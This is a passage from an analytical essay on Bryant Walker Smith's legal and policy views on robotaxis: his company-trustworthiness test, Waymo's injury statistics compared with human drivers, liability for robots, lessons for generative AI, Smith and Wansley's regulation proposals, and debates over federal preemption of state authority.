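Waymo was much more candid than Cruise, but it showed poor foresight despite a public warning. A company can therefore be honest about its failures and still be unprepared for them, which is a serious problem for a proxy that is supposed to predict safety. Smith's test does require a company's belief in its own safety to be *reasonable*, but an official who checks this has to return to the technical questions that the proxy was meant to make easier.

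### Can officials measure trustworthiness?

A company that knows the test can do things just to pass it, such as publishing a thoughtful safety philosophy, hiring respected advisers and apologizing well. Diamantis (2019), a law professor who writes about corporate character, discusses the similar objection that character traits are easy to fake.

The best protection is to look for behavior that is hard to fake. Smith wants safety data that outsiders can obtain and verify, and that record failures as well as successes. Publishing those data would hurt a company with something to hide, and so would letting injured customers take it to court. But candor can also make a company look bad. If one developer reports every near miss and its rival reports only what the law requires, a careless official may conclude that the rival is safer.

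Measurement is also difficult because the outline has no scores or weights and relies on words like "reasonably" and "appropriately". After the power outage, one official could have passed Waymo for its explanation while another failed it for missing the committee's warning. If a state refused a permit on this basis, the company could fairly call the decision arbitrary.

The test gives much stronger grounds for keeping a company off the road than for believing its cars are safe. Smith told the senators that "dishonest companies do not belong on our roads", and a proven lie about safety data is a good reason to doubt everything else the company reports.

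### What Waymo's crash record can settle

Smith's argument for a proxy was strongest when nobody had driven enough miles. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
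| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo had about three crashes involving a serious injury or death where human drivers would have had about 58. Crashes that injured pedestrians were down 93%. The smallest clear improvement was in front-to-rear collisions, where injury crashes were down 48%.

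Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and it publishes the report numbers so that others can repeat the work. Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes between human drivers, so Waymo raises the human rate for "any reported injury" to compensate. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. Waymo does not make this adjustment in the serious-injury comparison.

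In January, Zipper (2026) argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was open. These figures show that Waymo's robotaxis are safer than human drivers, as measured by injuries on the city streets where Waymo operates.

Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries, so the 95% reduction is not a death rate. Its mileage also falls just short of the 275 million miles that would be needed even if there were no deaths. The 1.09 benchmark is only roughly comparable, since it includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison excludes freeways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) similarly caution that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

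Crash rates also don't capture everything people mean by safety. A robotaxi can block an ambulance without hitting another vehicle, and a fleet with an excellent record on ordinary days may still stop traffic across a city during an evacuation. Officials can't use one company's record to judge a different company that wants to launch next month.

So the proxy now matters less for Waymo's ordinary driving in its established cities, where direct evidence of injuries is better. It still matters for newcomers, for rare emergencies, and whenever a company chooses its own statistics. In Stanford CIS's *Tesla's Dubious Claims About Autopilot's Safety Record*, Smith called comparisons between Autopilot's accident rate and the whole population's "ludicrous on their face", partly because Tesla's large, expensive cars protect people better in a crash than most vehicles.

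### "A marriage, not a wedding"

Smith also cautions against relying on a good record because the vehicle and its surroundings will change. "Safety is a marriage, not a wedding," he told the Senate committee. He wants each company to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is reasonably safe for a stated use. He wants the company to keep updating it for as long as the vehicle is on the road, and outsiders to keep challenging it.

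Cars can stay in use for decades, outlasting the federal standards that applied when they were new and even the companies that made them. Smith also expects automated driving to widen NHTSA's job. A car with worn-out brakes does not necessarily have a defect under federal law, because its owner may have neglected it. But if an automated driving system drives that car anyway, the *system* may be defective. NHTSA would need more money and staff to supervise this, including what Smith calls hackers in the best sense, people who can take a system apart and question its assumptions.

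In July 2026, Waymo announced that it was preparing to drive without a human specialist in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, and that it had begun driving a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. The 271 million miles are good evidence of the company's skill, but Waymo still needs separate evidence for a new vehicle in a new city.

### Liability for robots

Smith's most developed work on machines other than cars concerns liability. In *It's Not the Robot's Fault!* (2019), Smith and the Russian legal scholar Andrey Neznamov compare American and Russian law on harm from cyberphysical systems, which are combinations of software and hardware that act in and on the physical world. They conclude that existing law in both countries will "bend rather than break".

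Smith and Neznamov are most interested in the case of a careful manufacturer whose robot behaves unreasonably. A company might simulate billions of kilometers of driving and still miss the particular sunlight that makes its vehicle swerve into a truck. They compare this to an old American case about an exploding soda bottle, in which the producer was liable even if it had inspected its bottles reasonably. Courts could revive that strict approach for robots. They could also demand more supervision and updating after the sale, or decide that a company should have foreseen almost anything.

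The article also sketches one possible set of rules, using a sidewalk delivery robot that causes a cyclist to crash:

| Who | When they would be liable | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bystander | Only for reckless or deliberate harm | A jogger pays for kicking the robot into the cyclist's path on purpose, but not for doing it carelessly |
| User or maintenance company | For carelessness | The maintenance company pays if it failed to clean the sensors |
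| Developer or deployer | Whenever the robot performs unreasonably | The developer pays if the robot misreads data from clean sensors |
| Insurer | For any harm the robot causes | The insurer pays the cyclist, then recovers the money from the jogger who kicked the robot |

Smith firmly rejects making a robot a legal person. It would be hard to say where one robot ends, since an automated car could count as one system, a thousand electronic control units, or a small part of a connected fleet. Personhood would also achieve little, because a robot has no money to pay a victim, and engineers can correct its behavior by changing its software instead of fining or jailing it. Neznamov was slightly more open to the idea, but both suggest that legislatures may instead want to require a competent company or other entity to vouch for every cyberphysical system, much as the Uniform Act requires for automated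 cars.

### Generative AI

In *What Automated Driving Can Teach Us About Generative AI*, a short set of slides, Smith (2023) applied lessons from automated driving to systems that produce text and images. Some are familiar from his work on cars: hype distorts expectations, automation depends on humans, and existing law is still relevant. He also asked whether a developer should have to prove that its system is safe or a regulator should have to prove that it is dangerous. Other questions were whether an AI application is a product, a service, an agent or something else, and whether the law should focus on the technology or on the company.

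The slides leave these questions open and do not apply Smith's test for robotaxi companies to a maker of chatbots. His work gives some support for inferring that he would judge an AI developer by the same test. He describes a 2020 book chapter on the ethics of AI in transport as concluding with the trustworthiness of companies that deploy "advanced technologies". His other writing on AI is scattered, and includes an article on an image generator's attempts to illustrate a famous injury case, another on automated systems that restrain humans from using lethal force, and a web resource titled "Hierarchy of AI Fears".

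The comparison with cars is weaker where software causes no physical injury. Every liability scenario in the 2019 article ends in physical harm. A chatbot that invents a damaging rumor or gives a business bad financial advice causes a different kind of loss, and American courts are generally more reluctant to award negligence damages for lost money alone than for physical injury. Chatbots can also contribute to physical harm, since someone may follow a chatbot's advice and take a dangerous dose of a drug. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* therefore draws too sharp a contrast between a language model, which may produce nonsense, and a self-driving car, which can kill. But in the drug example a human decision comes between the software and the injury, which makes it harder to show who caused it.

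Generative AI also has no obvious unit, like the mile, for comparing safety. Waymo can compare its crashes per mile with those of human drivers on similar streets, whereas one language model may draft letters, write software and discuss symptoms. With less direct evidence of safety, officials might need to rely more on the developer's character. But the idea that the company is the driver fits generative AI less well, because a robotaxi company controls its fleet every day, while a developer that lets people download and modify its model may have no control over what they do with it.

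### Power and jobs

Smith goes beyond safety in two of the 2023 slides. In one he suggests that centralization may matter more than automation, and in the other he calls power "the key question". He developed that concern in his 2026 answers to senators, warning that a few automated driving companies, or governments that those companies want to please, could end up with "vast power" over how people live. For example, he wrote, governments can obtain information from companies that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. Automated driving companies have publicly stated that they do not hand over data automatically, but Smith thinks the law should guarantee this protection instead of leaving it to each company's policy.

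This argument extends to other AI more easily than the liability rules do, because it does not depend on anyone being physically hurt. A company that makes no mistakes could still hold too much power. The trustworthiness test does little about that, since it covers whether a company keeps its promises but not how much of daily life should depend on one company.

Smith told Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester that her concern about jobs was justified and added, "I don't have good answers." New jobs may replace the old ones, as in earlier industrial revolutions, or they may not. He expects the transition to be painful for some people and communities either way. So far, he wrote, the automated driving industry has created far more jobs than it has eliminated, and he credits the federal research that helped start it decades ago.

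He wants more of that research, along with early-warning systems to show which workers are losing out. He also argues that everyone in the United States should share in the wealth from AI, because people supply the data that train it and many employees are training their own replacements. He would like policy to give people room to care for children, look after the elderly and mentor others, which is valuable work that markets pay for badly or not at all. Smith thinks AI agents might help by finding people with shared interests and coordinating their bargaining power against companies. He expects that governments will have to act because companies are unlikely to share the wealth on their own, but he does not specify a tax or payment to spread it.

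## Who should regulate robotaxis

Smith's concern about concentrated power is most concrete for robotaxis, because one company already leads the American market by a wide margin. He and Matthew Wansley proposed a plan for dealing with this concentration in *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026). States and cities would have to adopt most of the plan, so it depends on Congress leaving them the power to regulate.

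### A plan for a market with one big company

Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week when the article appeared. In late 2025 it provided 22% of the ride-hailing trips that began and ended in San Francisco, where it competes with Uber and Lyft. Zoox had only recently opened in Las Vegas, and Tesla's cars in Austin generally still carried an employee who could intervene.

Size helps a robotaxi company in two ways. An automated driving system costs billions of dollars to develop, but the company can then copy it into every car it runs. Cars in a busy network are also closer to their next rider, so they spend less time empty. Even Waymo's cars in San Francisco run empty more than 40% of the time, and a newcomer with fewer riders would probably do worse. Uber and Lyft dominate ride-hailing for similar reasons, but they can't raise fares very far while most of their customers could drive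 instead. If people give up their cars because of robotaxis, companies will have more room to raise fares.

Smith and Wansley also see a political opportunity, because lawmakers can for now ask more of robotaxi companies than of car owners. About 92% of American households have a vehicle, and many would fight new charges or insurance requirements. Robotaxis belong to a handful of companies that are not yet entrenched. Uber grew popular before many cities could enforce their existing rules or write new ones.

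However, rules that apply only to robotaxis can backfire. San Francisco taxes robotaxi and Uber rides but not trips in private cars, which gives people a small reason to drive themselves. Smith and Wansley would prefer to charge every kind of travel for the costs it imposes on other people. If that is politically impossible, they would settle for charging all motor vehicles, then all fleets, then all automated vehicles, and robotaxis alone only as a last resort.

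| Problem | Proposed rule | How it would work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pollution | Robotaxis run on electricity or another alternative fuel | Lawmakers would require now what California requires of automated vehicles from model year 2031 |
| Congestion | Prices for scarce road space | Private drivers and robotaxi companies would both pay to enter crowded centers, use busy roads and park |
| Surveillance | Limits on reusing sensor data | A company would follow a set process before using identifiable footage for anything except running and improving its vehicles |
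| Barriers to new competitors | Open entry | Any company that passes the safety checks could run as many vehicles as it likes |
| Subscriptions that lock riders in | A right to cancel | A rider could leave at any time and get back the unused part of the fee |
| One dominant app | Access for other apps | The dominant company would have to let other apps offer its rides, and smaller companies could choose whether to |

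Smith and Wansley would require robotaxi companies to charge "rider-neutral" fares, meaning that two riders pay the same price for the same trip under the same demand. Fares could still rise at rush hour. Companies would report the fare for every ride to a regulator, who could compare similar trips and detect differences in price. Without this rule, a company with little competition could notice that a woman who sold her car has stopped turning down expensive rides. It could then start charging her more than a neighbor who still has a car. Anyone who expects this has a reason to keep driving.

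A company could get around this by raising prices in neighborhoods where many people have sold their cars, so Smith and Wansley suggest limiting how finely it can divide a city. A monopolist could also raise everyone's fares. They would give regulators a standby power to set fares, hoping that the threat is enough. This looks like the weakest part of the plan, because regulators would need the power only once a company had become dominant, which is when Smith and Wansley expect regulation to be hardest.

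They also want a reserve of vehicles for emergencies. A profitable fleet is probably too small for a hurricane evacuation, and price-gouging laws limit what a company can earn by keeping spare cars for emergencies. Emergency officials would decide how many vehicles the industry must have ready, and regulators would divide that number among companies by market share. The state could cover the cost. Companies would also have to take part in simulated disasters, which is a sensible precaution after Waymo's trouble in the San Francisco outage.

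If robotaxis replace many private cars, curb parking could become bike lanes or wider sidewalks, and garages could become housing. Transit agencies could drop some nearly empty bus routes and spend the money on busy ones, provided low-income riders got subsidized robotaxi trips instead. Smith and Wansley are rightly tentative about this, because it depends on fares falling a long way. Waymo's co-chief executive has said the equipment on one of its cars can cost as much as $100,000.

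Tal Zarsky, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in April 2026, recommended it but thought it neglected some privacy benefits. Carmakers have collected data on how people brake and accelerate, and some of that data reached brokers and affected insurance premiums. A robotaxi passenger produces no such record. The criticism is fair, although the robotaxi company still learns where the passenger goes. Zarsky also expects many households to keep one car for emergencies and give up the others. If so, the reserve fleet could be smaller than Smith and Wansley's argument suggests, but it would matter a great deal to households with no car.

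### Who controls what today

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, NHTSA sets standards for new vehicles, investigates defects and seeks recalls. It has written no safety standard specifically for automated driving, but it has required companies to report crashes since 2021 and investigates problems as they appear. Waymo, for example, issued a recall after one of its cars hit a pickup truck hanging off a tow truck.

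States license drivers, register vehicles, set insurance requirements and write the rules of the road. They can also order a vehicle or a driver off the road, which proved important with Cruise. In the summer of 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi collided with a firetruck, the California DMV made the company cut its fleet in half. That October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit about three weeks after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian, and NHTSA fined the company almost a year later.

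States do not always use these powers well. Arizona let Uber test automated vehicles with little scrutiny, and in March 2018 one of them killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The employee assigned to watch the road was looking at her phone. Smith and Wansley think regulators might have prevented the crash by asking Uber how it kept such employees alert.

### Two seat-belt cases

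Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a conflicting state law. Preemption is *express* when Congress writes into the law what states may not do. The 1966 Act, for instance, bars a state from setting a standard for an aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard already covers, unless the two are identical. Preemption is *implied* when a court infers it, for example because nobody could obey both laws or because the state law would frustrate the purpose of the federal one.

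The 1966 Act also has a "savings clause", which preserves some state law. It provides that a manufacturer can still be liable for an injury even if its product met every federal standard. Smith used two Supreme Court cases to show the senators that this wording doesn't settle whether such a manufacturer can be held liable.

In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal rules let automakers choose between airbags and automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court held that federal law blocked a crash victim's claim that her car should have had an airbag. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), federal rules also gave automakers a choice, between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for certain seats, but the Court let a victim's family proceed with their claim that the car should have had a lap-and-shoulder belt.

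The cases differed in why regulators had offered the choice. In *Geier*, the Court found that regulators wanted a mix of devices on the road, so a jury that insisted on airbags would have undermined the policy. In *Williamson*, regulators had mainly doubted that the better belts were worth the cost, so a jury could disagree without undermining any larger plan.

A robotaxi case could easily raise the same problem. Suppose a future federal standard lets companies use either cameras alone or cameras with laser sensors, and a camera-only car hits a cyclist at night. Whether the cyclist could argue that the car needed lasers would depend on what a court later decides the regulators were trying to achieve.

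### Smith's case for leaving states alone

Smith testified at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on February 4, 2026, that preempting state and local authority would be "profoundly short-sighted". He expected it to bring years of litigation over what the law meant, leaving states and companies unsure what they could do. He also warned that it could weaken states' power to remove unsafe vehicles, with no guarantee that NHTSA would step in.

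Smith's more unusual argument is that communities should be able to restrict automated vehicles. He compared this power to a "steam release valve" on a boiler, because a town that can refuse the vehicles is less likely to erupt in anger at having them imposed. He would not advise any town to ban them, and would tell it to be "concerned about automated driving but terrified about conventional driving", but he thinks he can have that conversation only if the town is free to say no. He said the industry could survive "a few modern-day Mackinac Islands", referring to the Michigan resort island that bans cars.

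This political prediction is plausible, but Smith offered no evidence that local bans reduce opposition elsewhere. Protecting *state* power also does not guarantee towns a choice. When cities tried to restrict Uber and Lyft, the companies went to state legislatures, which often overrode the cities. Robotaxi companies could do the same without help from Congress.

Smith wants federal action. He asked Congress to give the Department of Transportation instructions and the money to carry them out, and predicted that many states would then happily defer.

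### Three questions about the SELF DRIVE Act

Smith sent the senators his written answers on February 27, while the House was considering the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026. He listed twelve questions about the bill's preemption language.

Smith asked whom the bill covers. Its duties fall almost entirely on "manufacturers of automated driving systems [ADS] and manufacturers of ADS-equipped vehicles." If courts read "manufacturers" narrowly, a robotaxi might reach the road without any company owing those duties. If they read it broadly, states might lose authority over many other businesses, possibly including fleet owners and firms that supply remote assistants.

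One part of the bill says a state may not prohibit a manufacturer from "offering" an automated vehicle "for sale", but another part preserves the state's power to enforce "any law" that relates "to the sale" of such vehicles. A law that forbids certain sales seems to fall under both parts.

The third matters most for robotaxis. The bill would stop states from prohibiting a manufacturer, "in whole or in part", from "introducing" its vehicles "into interstate commerce". Smith asked whether a state could still regulate a manufacturer that runs its own ride service. California's utilities commission now decides which robotaxi companies may charge for rides, and a company might argue that a refusal is a partial prohibition. It could make the same argument against the fare rules that Smith and Wansley propose.

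Congress could fix some of these problems with better drafting, for example by stating whether the law covers the *operation* of a vehicle, so the questions are stronger evidence against this draft than against federal legislation in general. The seat-belt cases better support Smith's general point, because the 1966 Act looked straightforward and courts still took decades to work out what it meant.

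### The industry's case for a national law

Waymo and Tesla both sent representatives to the hearing. Farrah (2026), in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, spoke for the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, which he heads. Its members include Waymo and Zoox but not Tesla. He argued that only the federal government can set uniform rules for vehicle design, construction and performance. A company that wants to leave out the steering wheel needs one national rule, since it can't sensibly build a different car for every state.

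State rules differ a great deal. Arizona asks a company for a plan for dealing with the police and a written statement that it meets the legal requirements. California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, plus another to charge passengers. Farrah counted 26 states with laws on deploying automated vehicles. In the others, a company may have to rely on Smith's argument that automated driving is probably legal, which is a shaky basis for a large investment.

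The strongest version of this argument draws on Smith's own worry about monopoly. Waymo, the market leader, can afford lawyers and lobbyists in every state it enters. A startup may not be able to, so a patchwork of state rules could protect Waymo from competitors.

Farrah's argument about delay carries the most moral weight. More than 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. If robotaxis are much safer than human drivers, as Waymo's injury record indicates for the streets it serves, more people die with every year of needless delay. Farrah cited an estimate from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, that replacing 1.3% of California's drivers with automated vehicles could have prevented 411 deaths from 2020 to 2022, and that replacing 13% could have prevented 1,342. Replacing ten times as many drivers thus prevents only about three times as many deaths, so the result must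 depend heavily on which drivers are replaced.

He also warned about China, where a 2020 national strategy called for at least 20% of new vehicles sold in 2030 to be capable of level 4 automation. More than 50 Chinese cities are testing automated vehicles. The Chinese company WeRide has licenses in five countries, and several of its rivals plan to expand abroad.

Smith had a good reply on China when he told the senators that, under current Chinese law, a company must negotiate with each city where it wants to run vehicles without a safety driver. China's industry has therefore grown under its own patchwork of local requirements. National support and funding may explain its progress better than uniform rules do.

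Smith's reply on deaths is only partly convincing. He pointed out that driving in the United States is twice as dangerous per mile as in Canada or Australia, and that those countries did not get safer by using automated vehicles. Congress could save many lives with measures that already work, but it could speed up robotaxis too, so the comparison doesn't show that delay is harmless. The better objection is that state law may not be the main cause of delay. Waymo built its business in Arizona and California under two very different sets of rules, and it must also map each new city, find depots and pay for expensive cars.

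The need for uniformity also varies with the vehicle. A truck that may drive itself in one state but not the next is of little use for long-distance freight, and Farrah asked Congress to let self-driving trucks cross state lines without a human on board. A robotaxi needs uniform rules less because it usually stays in one metropolitan area. Farrah also backed a bill that would stop states from using driver's license rules to keep people with disabilities from riding alone. Narrow provisions like these are much easier to understand than the broad language Smith criticized, and they would leave most state authority in place.

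### Could NHTSA take over?

Even a clear federal law would need someone to enforce it. Smith told the senators that NHTSA's workforce is about the size of the staff at one Amazon warehouse. Its automated driving team, he wrote, has fewer people than a single McDonald's. The Trump administration cut that team heavily, and the agency had already been missing deadlines from Congress for years before the cuts.

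The industry does not really dispute that NHTSA needs more money, and Farrah supported increasing its funding. He also proposed that companies prepare a safety case for each automated driving system and provide it on request, an idea close to Smith's. But a safety case protects the public only if somebody with the right expertise asks for it, reads it and challenges it. Congress would have to build a staff with that expertise before it removed state oversight, or for a time nobody would be doing this work.

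NHTSA can move quickly when its leaders want it to. For years it left requests for exemptions from its standards unanswered until companies withdrew them. In June 2025 it announced a faster process, and that August it gave Zoox an exemption to demonstrate its vehicle, in which passengers face each other. Zoox began offering free rides in Las Vegas the next month, according to *Regulating Robotaxis*. The exemption weakens the claim that unusual designs must wait for a new law, although federal law limits exemptions by purpose or by number of vehicles. But it is poor evidence that NHTSA could replace the states, because approving one company's request takes far less work than supervising every fleet in the country for decades.

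NHTSA's 2026 investigation of Tesla's Cybercab is a better test of the agency's capacity. Because manufacturers certify their own vehicles, NHTSA has to find out for itself whether the car meets standards that assume a human driver. Congress or NHTSA could remove that uncertainty by rewriting the federal standards, as the industry has asked. Preempting the states would not remove it, because no state created it.

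Smith warned that the SELF DRIVE Act could stop NHTSA from requiring even basic manual controls in robotaxis, and might stop states from requiring them too. A firefighter who needed to move a disabled robotaxi would then depend on the company having chosen to include those controls.
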